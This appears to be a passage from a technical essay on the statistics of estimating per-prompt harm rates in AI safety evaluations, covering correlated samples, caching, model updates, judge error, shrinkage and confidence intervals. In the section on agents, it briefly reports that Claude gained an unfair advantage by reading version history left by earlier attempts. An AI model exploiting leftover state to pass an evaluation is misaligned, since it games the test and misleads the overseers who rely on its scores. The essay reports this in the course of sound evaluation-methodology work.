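A disturbance that affects all prompts in a run equally shifts every estimate by the same amount and leaves the covariance across prompts unchanged, and no analysis of that run alone can detect it.

The best data on timing come from Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent one physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They report that daily and weekly cycles account for about 20% of the variance and move the average score by up to 14% of the scale.

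The 20% refers to averages of ten answers, and the published figures imply a much smaller r. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.0068. The actual variance, calculated from the reported strength of the cycles, was about 0.0069. r is therefore about 0.002, or at most about 0.013 allowing for sampling error.

Some of the cycles may be due to chance. Tschisgale and Wulff found six peaks, but they set a 5% significance threshold separately at each of nearly 90 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance.

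Other evidence on timing is weaker. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a GPT-4.1 agent on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend, and found relatively stable average results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports only anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day. None of these studies measured harm labels, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a value of r for such labels.

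Agents can create much stronger dependence because they act on an environment that may outlast a single attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data or a shared memory limit can make several attempts fail together. It also reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The remedy is to start every attempt from a clean environment. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that evaluators must reset an agent's side effects between attempts.

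Fixed conditions need recording too, because the harm rate is defined under those conditions. In Anthropic's tests of a coding benchmark, removing the limits on computing resources raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues ran the same Claude model under two different names in the system prompt and got reliability scores of 0.988 and 0.793, though they used only ten tasks, so two tasks could account for the gap. Differences like these change the rate for every attempt, but they make attempts within a run correlated only if the conditions vary between runs.

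The evaluator can correct for shared conditions by holding out whole runs. If the labels from one run are predicted using only labels from other runs, the shared disturbance no longer enters the covariance, provided conditions in different runs are independent. The simplest design needs no extra completions. The evaluator goes through the whole list of prompts five times, preferably on different days, drawing one completion per prompt each time, rather than drawing all five completions for one prompt before moving to the next. Each of a prompt's five completions then belongs to a different run, and ordinary held-out regression needs no change.

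With several completions in each of at least two runs, the evaluator can also estimate r. The covariance of labels within a run, minus the covariance between runs, equals r times the average of p(1 − p). If all the completions came from one run, the evaluator cannot separate the part of the within-run covariance due to r from the part that is also present between runs.

### Cached and greedy outputs

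In the last row of the table, r = 1, all five completions for a prompt are copies. This can happen when a system stores a response and returns it for repeated requests, or when an evaluator reuses one random seed. In the 1,000-prompt example, about 42 prompts would then show five harmful completions and about 958 would show none. Every held-out label would match the other four, so the regression would return the raw rates of 0 and 1 with no shrinkage. The regression could not distinguish this case from one where 42 prompts really did produce harm every time, because the data would be the same.

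If any two completions of a prompt are copies with some probability, and are otherwise independent, r equals that probability, so a 0.1 chance of copying gives an r of 0.1.

Greedy outputs (those at temperature 0) come close to this case, though on ordinary servers they aren't always identical. Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct outputs. After it switched to calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were the same. The 80 distinct outputs may not amount to 80 separate chances of harm, since many may differ only in a late phrase. Even a perfect estimate of the harm rate at temperature 0 is little evidence of the rate that users face at a higher temperature.

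Evaluators can check for cached responses by counting identical completions before fitting anything. At a normal temperature, long identical answers should be very rare, though short refusals may legitimately repeat. If long answers do repeat, evaluators can turn off response caching, use fresh seeds and draw the sample again. Caching only the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, because the software still draws new tokens. There seem to be no published figures on how often cached responses get into safety evaluations.

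### Updates between runs

A provider may also change the model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers do this for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. If an update cuts a prompt's harm rate from 30% to 5%, and three of its five completions were sampled before the update, the expected raw rate is 20%, which matches neither version's rate.

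How much a model update harms held-out regression depends on how it reorders the prompts. If the old and new rates are only loosely related, an old completion predicts a new one less well than it predicts another old one. The five replicates are then no longer interchangeable, so using a single rule for all of them is wrong.

The regression can still use old data if completions from the old model are the predictors and a completion from the new model is the target. It then estimates each prompt's expected rate under the new model, given its old results. The proof requires the new completion to be independent of the old ones given the prompt, but the prompt's rate can differ between the two models. Several completions from the new model allow a better estimate, because some can be added to the predictors.

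Detecting an update to a model behind an API now costs little. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and compare its average log probability over time. This can detect one step of further training. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for inputs on which tiny changes to the model greatly alter the output, then monitors only the output. The paper tests this method on 131 services from 34 providers.

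An evaluator could run such a test before and after each pass through the prompt list. A positive result shows that something changed, but even an easily detected change may barely affect harm rates. Neither paper measures how silent updates affect harm rates.

### Stopping at the first harmful output

Some evaluators sample a prompt until it produces harm or reaches a maximum number of completions. This stopping rule inflates the raw harm rate. With a maximum of five, a prompt with a true harm rate of 20% has an expected raw rate of 36%, because a harmful first completion gives a raw rate of 100%.

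Held-out regression fails more badly. Suppose a prompt's labels are 0, 0, 1. If we hold out either 0, the remaining labels include the 1, and if we hold out the 1, the remaining labels are both 0. No prompt that stopped has two harmful completions, so whenever the other labels include a harmful one, the held-out label must be harmless, whatever the prompt's harm rate. The fitted rule therefore gets the relationship backwards, predicting no harm when another completion was harmful and some harm when all the others were harmless.

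Likelihood methods still work when the evaluator stops sampling on seeing harm, because they use the probability of the observed labels at each possible harm rate p. For the labels 0, 0, 1, that probability is (1 − p)² × p, whether the evaluator planned three completions or stopped at the harmful one. The decision to stop depended only on labels already seen, so it adds no factor that involves p. With the earlier prior of a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the posterior mean is (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 19%, in both cases. A Beta prior fitted by maximum likelihood and the search over all priors both remain valid, but a Beta prior fitted to the mean and variance of the raw rates does not.

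Stopping at the first harmful completion doesn't reduce the number of moments of the prior that can be identified from the data. The share of prompts still clean after k completions estimates the average of (1 − p)^k, and these averages for k from 1 to 5 determine the first five moments.

Held-out prediction also works if it only predicts later completions from earlier ones. Among the prompts that were clean after four completions, the share that produced harm on the fifth is a valid estimate of their average harm rate. In the 1,000-prompt example, about 10 of the 910 fifth completions would be harmful, which again gives 0.011, but the standard error would be about 32% of the estimate instead of 14%. This method also gives no estimate for prompts that have already produced harm, because nobody sampled them again.

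Stopping early saves few completions when harm is rare. In the example, 900 prompts need all five completions, and stopping early on the other 100 saves at most 400 completions out of 5,000. An evaluator who wants to sample adaptively can first draw the same number of completions, K, for every prompt, fit the regression to those, and analyse any later completions with a likelihood method.

Discarding completions after seeing them causes a related bias. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how repeatable an agent's scores are among runs where it made a genuine attempt. The paper warns that selecting runs by outcome can bias the variance estimate, so it also reports the figures without the selection. No study appears to have measured how much early stopping or discarding completions distorts pooled harm rates.

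### Related prompts

Prompts in a safety benchmark often resemble one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* represented prompts' meanings as vectors and measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 prompt sets scored above 0.6. Three parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and one set from the security tool Garak reached 0.88. On four Garak sets, treating all prompts as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

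Similarity between prompts has little effect on the estimated harm rates of the prompts on the list, because the completions remain independent once those rates are fixed. But if the evaluator wants to apply the fitted rule or the average to new prompts, the effective N falls. At the upper end of the range, the 50 prompts with one harmful completion in the example would count as about nine, and the standard error of the zero-count estimate would rise from 14% to about 33% of the estimate. An evaluator can test the rule for new prompts by leaving a whole cluster out of the fit and then predicting that cluster's labels.

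In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for clustered questions, which widens the error bars, still gave intervals with the wrong coverage when there were few questions. They recommend instead a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* also infers the clusters from the text, and reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% compared with models that ignored them. But it assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one rate. This could hide the most dangerous wording, since ordinary rewordings changed harm rates considerably in Angell and colleagues' tests. A safer use of clusters is to add the average label of a prompt's neighbours as another predictor. The regression can then give it little weight if similar prompts behave differently.

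### Judge error

If a judge makes mistakes at random, the labels are still independent, and held-out regression correctly estimates how often the judge will flag a completion. But that rate may be very different from how often a completion is harmful.

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 prompts never produce harm, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions. With K = 5, we would expect 950 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 46, of these prompts to have exactly one flag. The worked example had 50 prompts with one flag, and its estimate of 0.011 for zero-count prompts depends on that count, so nearly all of the estimate could come from the judge's false alarms.

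Measured false-alarm rates are often well above 1%:

| Source | What the judge labelled | False alarms | Harmful cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ATTCK-R* (2026) | 279 responses, compared with human labels | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) | 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, six judges | 9% for one judge, 27% for the worst | 11% to 21% |

These rates don't transfer directly to other evaluations. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested judgements of requests, which is a different task from judging completions. The calculation from Angell and colleagues' data on Olmo-3-7B put an upper bound of about 1 in 50,000 on the false alarm rate. The gap is probably so large because harmless completions vary in how hard they are to judge. An answer that discusses a dangerous topic without giving real help is harder to recognise as harmless than a short refusal.

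*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that when the judge flagged exactly one of several completions, the flag was correct only 54% of the time. At that rate, only 27 of the 50 single-flag prompts in the example would have a correct flag, and the zero-count estimate would fall from 0.011 to 0.006. These figures are only illustrative, because the share of single flags that are correct depends on how common harm is among the prompts.

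Judge errors can change how methods rank. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the adversarial method with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged completions per request instead of stopping at the first, which is another reason to avoid early stopping.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

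true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If both error rates are the same for every prompt, the evaluator can apply the formula to each pooled estimate as well as to the overall average. With 1% false alarms and 14.8% misses, the zero-count estimate falls from 1.1% to 0.12%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points from sampling noise alone, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

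The correction also needs very precise error rates. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes almost 10,000 harmless completions with human labels. *ATTCK-R* had 157, so its false-alarm rate of 9.6% has a standard error of 2.3 points. Applying that rate to the example would turn the overall flagged rate of 4.2% into an estimated true rate of −7%, a clear sign that the rate doesn't fit the example.

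Checking the flags is more practical when harm is rare. The example contains only 208 flagged completions, so people could read all of them. This would remove false alarms but not misses, which the evaluator can estimate by checking a random sample of the unflagged completions. Checking every flag by the same standard keeps the labels independent, because each new label depends only on its own completion. If people checked only prompts with a single flag, a completion's final label would also depend on the labels of the prompt's other four completions.

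If the judge changes partway through, the evaluator can rescore all the stored completions with one version of it, but rescoring can't correct for a change in the model that generated them.

Judge errors may also cluster by prompt. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but all the false alarms fall on 1% of the harmless prompts because the model's usual answers to them confuse the judge. Nine or ten harmless prompts would then have five flags each, and none would have just one. The estimated rates for the flagged prompts would be near 0.86, and more sampling would make these wrong estimates look more certain. Reading one completion from each flagged prompt would expose the mistake. Published error rates are averages over mixed sets of responses, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly a judge's errors cluster by prompt.

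## Ranking, worst cases and error bars

Estimates with a low total squared error can still lead to poor decisions, even when the completions are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. An evaluator may want to know which prompts to fix first, how many exceed an acceptable harm rate, or how high the worst prompt's rate is. Each question needs a different calculation from the same counts.

### Why shrunken estimates are too close together

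In the example with 1,000 prompts and five completions each, the estimated variance of the true rates across prompts is 0.0187. The raw rates have a higher variance, 0.0229, because they contain sampling noise. The shrunken estimates from the held-out regression have a lower variance, 0.0141, because all prompts with the same count get the same estimate, roughly the average of their true rates, which hides the differences among those prompts. Exact posterior means would also vary too little, and only more information about each prompt reduces the problem.

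The problem is worst at the extremes. Ten prompts have raw rates above 90%, but no held-out estimate is higher than 86%. Counting prompts above 90% therefore gives ten with the raw rates and zero with the held-out estimates, and neither is a sensible estimate of how many prompts have true harm rates that high. Moving every held-out estimate 15% further from the average would restore the right variance, but it would put all ten of those prompts at 99%, hardly better than the raw rates.

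### Counting prompts above a threshold

A better way to count the prompts whose harm rate exceeds a threshold is to add up each prompt's posterior probability of exceeding it. This requires an explicit prior, because held-out regression estimates only means. Under the Beta distribution fitted to the example, the chance that a prompt's harm rate exceeds 50% is 97% after five harmful completions out of five, 80% after four, 49% after three, 19% after two and 3% after one. These probabilities add up to about 28 over all prompts, while 30 prompts have raw rates above 50% and 18 have held-out estimates above 50%.

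The next table repeats the count for three thresholds. Its last column gives the lowest and highest counts possible across all priors that exactly reproduce the observed frequencies.

| Harm rate above | Raw rates | Held-out estimates | Fitted Beta | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 98 | 44 to 183 |
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 28 | 12 to 46 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 to 16 |

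The three methods agree almost perfectly at the 10% threshold, but that doesn't make their estimates accurate. The true number could be less than half what they estimate or almost twice as large. Five completions per prompt are enough for decent posterior means but far too few to estimate this number well.

These ranges also ignore sampling noise. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) accounts for it by searching over all priors whose expected frequencies are close enough to the observed ones. The usual shortcut is to apply the threshold to the raw rates and resample the prompts to get an error bar. In Ye's simulations, this shortcut's intervals contained the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 settings.

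Ye's own intervals always reached their target, but they are wide. One quantity Ye estimates is close to the share of prompts with a non-negligible rate. It counts a prompt fully if its rate is above a small cutoff, and partly if the rate is below. With 1,000 prompts, the median interval width for this quantity was 15 percentage points at K = 32 and 6 at K = 128. For the share of prompts with any rate above zero, the data support only a lower bound, since a prompt that has never produced harm may still have a tiny harm rate.

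### Ranking and flagging prompts

If every prompt has the same K and the evaluator uses only the labels, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, because the posterior mean and the probability of exceeding any threshold both rise with the number of harmful completions. Gu and Koenker (2020) prove the equivalent result for normal measurements with equal noise in *Invidious Comparisons*.

With unequal K, the order depends on the question. Suppose one prompt has two harmful completions out of five and another has 15 out of 50, and the prior is the earlier Beta with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5:

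| | 2 harmful out of 5 | 15 harmful out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw rate | 40% | 30% |
| Posterior mean | 25% | 28% |
| Chance that the harm rate exceeds 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Chance that the harm rate exceeds 40% | 14% | 3% |

An evaluator looking for prompts above 40% should investigate the first prompt, even though the second has the higher posterior mean. Gu and Koenker show how much the choice of criterion can matter, using an example in which 5% of units have a true value of 5 and the rest have values of −1 or 0.5, with noise that varies between units. The task is to find the top 5% while keeping the share of false selections at 10%. Ranking units by the chance that they belong to the top 5% finds 69% of those top units, compared with 39% when ranking by the chance that they are above zero. The latter does worse because it places units that are certainly a little above zero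 ahead of units that may be far above it.

The number of prompts to flag depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a dangerous prompt is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the evaluator should flag every prompt with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. In the 1,000-prompt example with a 50% threshold, that means flagging all 50 prompts with at least two harmful completions.

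Alternatively, the evaluator can limit the expected share of false flags. Flagging the 18 prompts with four or five harmful completions gives about two false flags, or 11%. Adding the 12 prompts with three raises the share to 27%.

Even an ideal ranking can select many of the wrong units when the data are noisy. Gu and Koenker calculate that when the true values and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, 53% of the units selected as the top tenth don't belong there. When the true values have five times the variance of the noise, the share is still 30%. In the 1,000-prompt example, the between-prompt variance is about 4.4 times the noise variance. For the Beta distribution that reproduces Llama-3.1-8B's results on plain requests, the noise variance is 54 times the between-prompt variance at K = 5. Harm rates aren't normally distributed, so the percentages don't apply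 exactly, but ranking such prompts from five completions each would mostly reflect luck.

### The worst prompt

The highest raw rate is a bad estimate of the highest harm rate because it tends to be too high. If 500 prompts all have a harm rate of 10%, then with K = 5 samples per prompt the highest raw rate is at least 60% in about 99% of evaluations. The highest posterior mean tends to be too low, because it doesn't account for the chance that one of many uncertain prompts is much worse than its estimate. The evaluator can instead estimate the highest harm rate by drawing one rate for each prompt from its posterior distribution, recording the highest, and repeating this thousands of times.

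Kher and colleagues use this method to evaluate GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. They give every prompt its own Beta prior, with no pooling, and compute three summaries from the posteriors: the average rate, the number of prompts above a threshold, and the rate of the worst prompt. Their labels record refusals, so the worst prompt is the one the model refuses least often. The model appears to refuse most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. But with probability 0.9, it refuses at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, and one such prompt would barely change the average over all 100.

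The three summaries also differed on ordinary tasks. On 27 web-search questions, a single run got 17 right. Repeated runs put the average success rate at 54%, but the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six.

Separate priors can make the worst-prompt summary misleading when K is small. Kher and colleagues use a = b = 0.5 for JailbreakBench. If the model refused all 100 prompts five times out of five, the median estimate for the worst prompt's harm rate under that prior would be 50%, even though the evaluator had seen no harm. With 50 refusals out of 50 on every prompt, the median would still be 7%. This happens because the prior gives each prompt a small chance of being dangerous, and those chances add up over 100 prompts. A prior fitted to all the prompts would give high rates little probability after 500 harmless completions. The JailbreakBench finding doesn't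 have this weakness, since a refusal rate below 2% can only come from a prompt that the model almost never refused.

The choice of prior also affects threshold counts. After five refusals out of five, the chance that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 95% is 27% with a = b = 1 and 89% with a = b = 0.1. Among 100 such prompts, we would therefore expect 27 or 89 to exceed the threshold, depending on the prior. Kher and colleagues found a gap of this size in their own data, where switching among five symmetric priors with five completions per prompt changed the average error in the JailbreakBench count by 60 to 70 prompts. They leave pooling across prompts to future work, and this result is a strong argument for it.

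### Sampling the most uncertain prompts

Kher and colleagues also choose which prompt to sample next. After each completion, their greedy algorithm picks the prompt whose next label should most reduce the variance of the threshold count. A prompt that is clearly above or below the threshold gets few further samples. They measured the saving against sampling all prompts equally often, at the same accuracy:

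| Task | Thresholds | Completions saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web-search questions (GAIA) | 50% to 95% | 40% to 67% |
| Household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld) | 50% to 95% | 20% to 53% |
| Refusals (JailbreakBench) | 50% to 80% | 54% to 84% |
| Refusals (JailbreakBench) | 95% | none |

At the 95% threshold, nearly every JailbreakBench prompt needs many refusals before its refusal rate is clearly above 95%, so all of them are about equally worth sampling. Safety evaluators are likely to care most about strict thresholds like this one, but the method saved no samples here. At 90%, the greedy algorithm never reached and held the accuracy of equal sampling.

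### Error bars for one prompt

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated evaluations to test the usual normal interval for a single proportion, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller samples. Resampling the data didn't fix this. The Wilson interval, which uses the noise variance implied by each candidate rate, and intervals from a flat Beta prior both worked well even for very small samples.

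For a prompt with no harm in five completions, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 43%. That interval is valid but nearly useless for 900 prompts at once. The fitted Beta from the example gives each of these prompts a 96% chance of having a harm rate below 5%. The results differ so much because the Wilson interval is designed to contain the true rate about 95% of the time for each prompt, whatever that prompt's rate is, while an empirical Bayes interval is designed to be right for about 95% of prompts on average.

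Average coverage does not show which prompts the intervals miss. In both of the populations that match the example's frequencies exactly, the interval from 0 to 5% for zero-count prompts misses only those with the highest harm rates, which matter most. If most zero-count prompts have a rate of zero, the interval contains the true rate for 92% of them, and the 68 it misses all have a rate of 12.4%. If nearly all have a rate of 0.73%, it contains the true rate for more than 99%, and the six it misses have a rate of 36%.

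The standard interval for shrunken estimates assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, even the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 74%, as *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows. The worst case arises when shrinkage is nearly total, so that every estimate is close to the overall average and the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the true values on each side. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of the true values can lie outside it.

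Their remedy keeps the shrunken estimate at the centre but widens the interval enough to allow for the least favourable distribution with the same variance (and, in the recommended version, the same fourth moment). In an application to US neighbourhoods, these intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long as the unshrunk ones on average. An interval with 95% coverage for every unit could not be that short, because its expected length can be at most 15% below that of the unshrunk interval. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for one prompt therefore has to sample that prompt more. The method also assumes that measurements are approximately normal, and five harm labels do not satisfy that assumption.

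### Error bars without an assumed prior

Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, construct intervals for a different target, the posterior mean or another posterior quantity. For the zero-count prompts in the example, the target would be the group's average harm rate rather than any single prompt's rate. The held-out estimate of that average is 1.1%, with a relative standard error of 14%, which gives an interval of about 0.8% to 1.4%.

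One method for building intervals starts from a preliminary estimate, corrects it using all the observations, and widens the interval to allow for the largest bias that any prior in a chosen class could cause. Common plug-in intervals account only for the variance. In one simulation with 10,000 normal observations, plug-in intervals were meant to contain the chance that a unit's true value was positive 90% of the time, but at some observed values they almost never did.

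Gu and colleagues applied intervals of this kind to a hiring experiment in Mexico City that sent each employer four applications from women and four from men. Kline and Walters had earlier estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. When Gu and colleagues accounted for sampling error, that lower bound fell to 2%. For employers who called back all four women and no men, it fell only from 97% to 88%. The experiment closely resembles a safety evaluation with a few completions per prompt, where conclusions drawn from one harmful completion are also likely to be more sensitive to sampling error than those drawn from several.

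Intervals for single units are even harder to build without a parametric prior. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, builds them from estimated posterior quantiles, such as the value that a unit's true mean has a 97.5% chance of falling below. With normal noise, the best possible error for these quantiles shrinks only logarithmically as the number of units grows, though coverage in Xie's simulations was close to the target. The problem is worse with five harm labels per prompt, because the quantiles are generally not identifiable no matter how many prompts there are.

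### Shrinkage across models

Averaging over prompts gives one harm rate per model, and its error bar depends on whether the prompts are treated as fixed. In the 1,000-prompt example, the average is 4.2%. Its standard error is 0.21 percentage points if the evaluator cares only about these prompts, and 0.48 points if they are a sample from a wider population. Treating all 5,000 completions as one independent sample gives 0.28 points, which is too large for the fixed prompts and too small for the wider population.

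An evaluator who compares 10 to 30 models could also pool across them, but N would then be the number of models, which is too small for a free regression like Auroral. James-Stein requires much less estimation. Under the normal model used in the Aurora supplement, estimating Auroral's coefficients from 20 units with five replicates each would add an error of about 0.20, as much as the plain mean's entire error.

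Shrinkage helps when the models are similar and the evaluation is small. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 completions from each of 12 models, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a rate of 4%. Four models have measured harm rates of 2%, three have 4%, four have 6% and one has 10%. The version of James-Stein that shrinks towards the average keeps 45% of each model's distance from the overall average of 4.5%. If the model measured at 10% really has that rate and the other 11 all have a true rate of 4%, shrinkage roughly halves the total squared error.

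As in the earlier example with ten prompts, shrinkage makes the outlier's own estimate worse. It lowers the estimate to 7%, even though the measured 10% was right and was three standard errors above the other models' average. Limiting how far any estimate can move, for example to one standard error, would leave the worst model at 8%. Reporting the raw rate and its Wilson interval next to the shrunken estimate also keeps the outlier visible.

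The issue mostly disappears with large evaluations. If each model's standard error is 0.2 points and the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, James-Stein moves each estimate only about 1% of the way toward the average.

Bowyer and colleagues expect results from models tested on the same prompts to be positively correlated, because a hard question tends to be hard for every model. If the prompts happen to be unusually provocative, all the measured harm rates rise together, and shrinking them towards their average can't correct the shift. This shared error doesn't add to the spread between models, so an evaluator who puts the full 0.48-point standard error into the James-Stein formula may shrink too much. For rates on these particular prompts, the right value is 0.21 points, because the remaining errors come from separate completions and are independent across models.

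Using the same prompts helps when comparing two models, because much of the error they share cancels in the difference. Kher and colleagues extend their adaptive method to this case by sampling both models on whichever prompt is most informative about the difference. In a simulation with 50 prompts and an average of half a completion per prompt for each model, their method identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for equal sampling.

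Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the models when their estimates are equally noisy. *Don't Pass@k* similarly proves that, with its flat prior, ranking by the posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the raw average. The prior therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable ranking. In the paper's tests of 11 models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, the ranking took an average of about 27 attempts per problem on one set and 44 on the other to settle into the order obtained from 80 attempts.

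The paper recommends not declaring a winner while the models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious, because two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the difference between the two models' estimates reaches 2.8 times the standard error of that difference.
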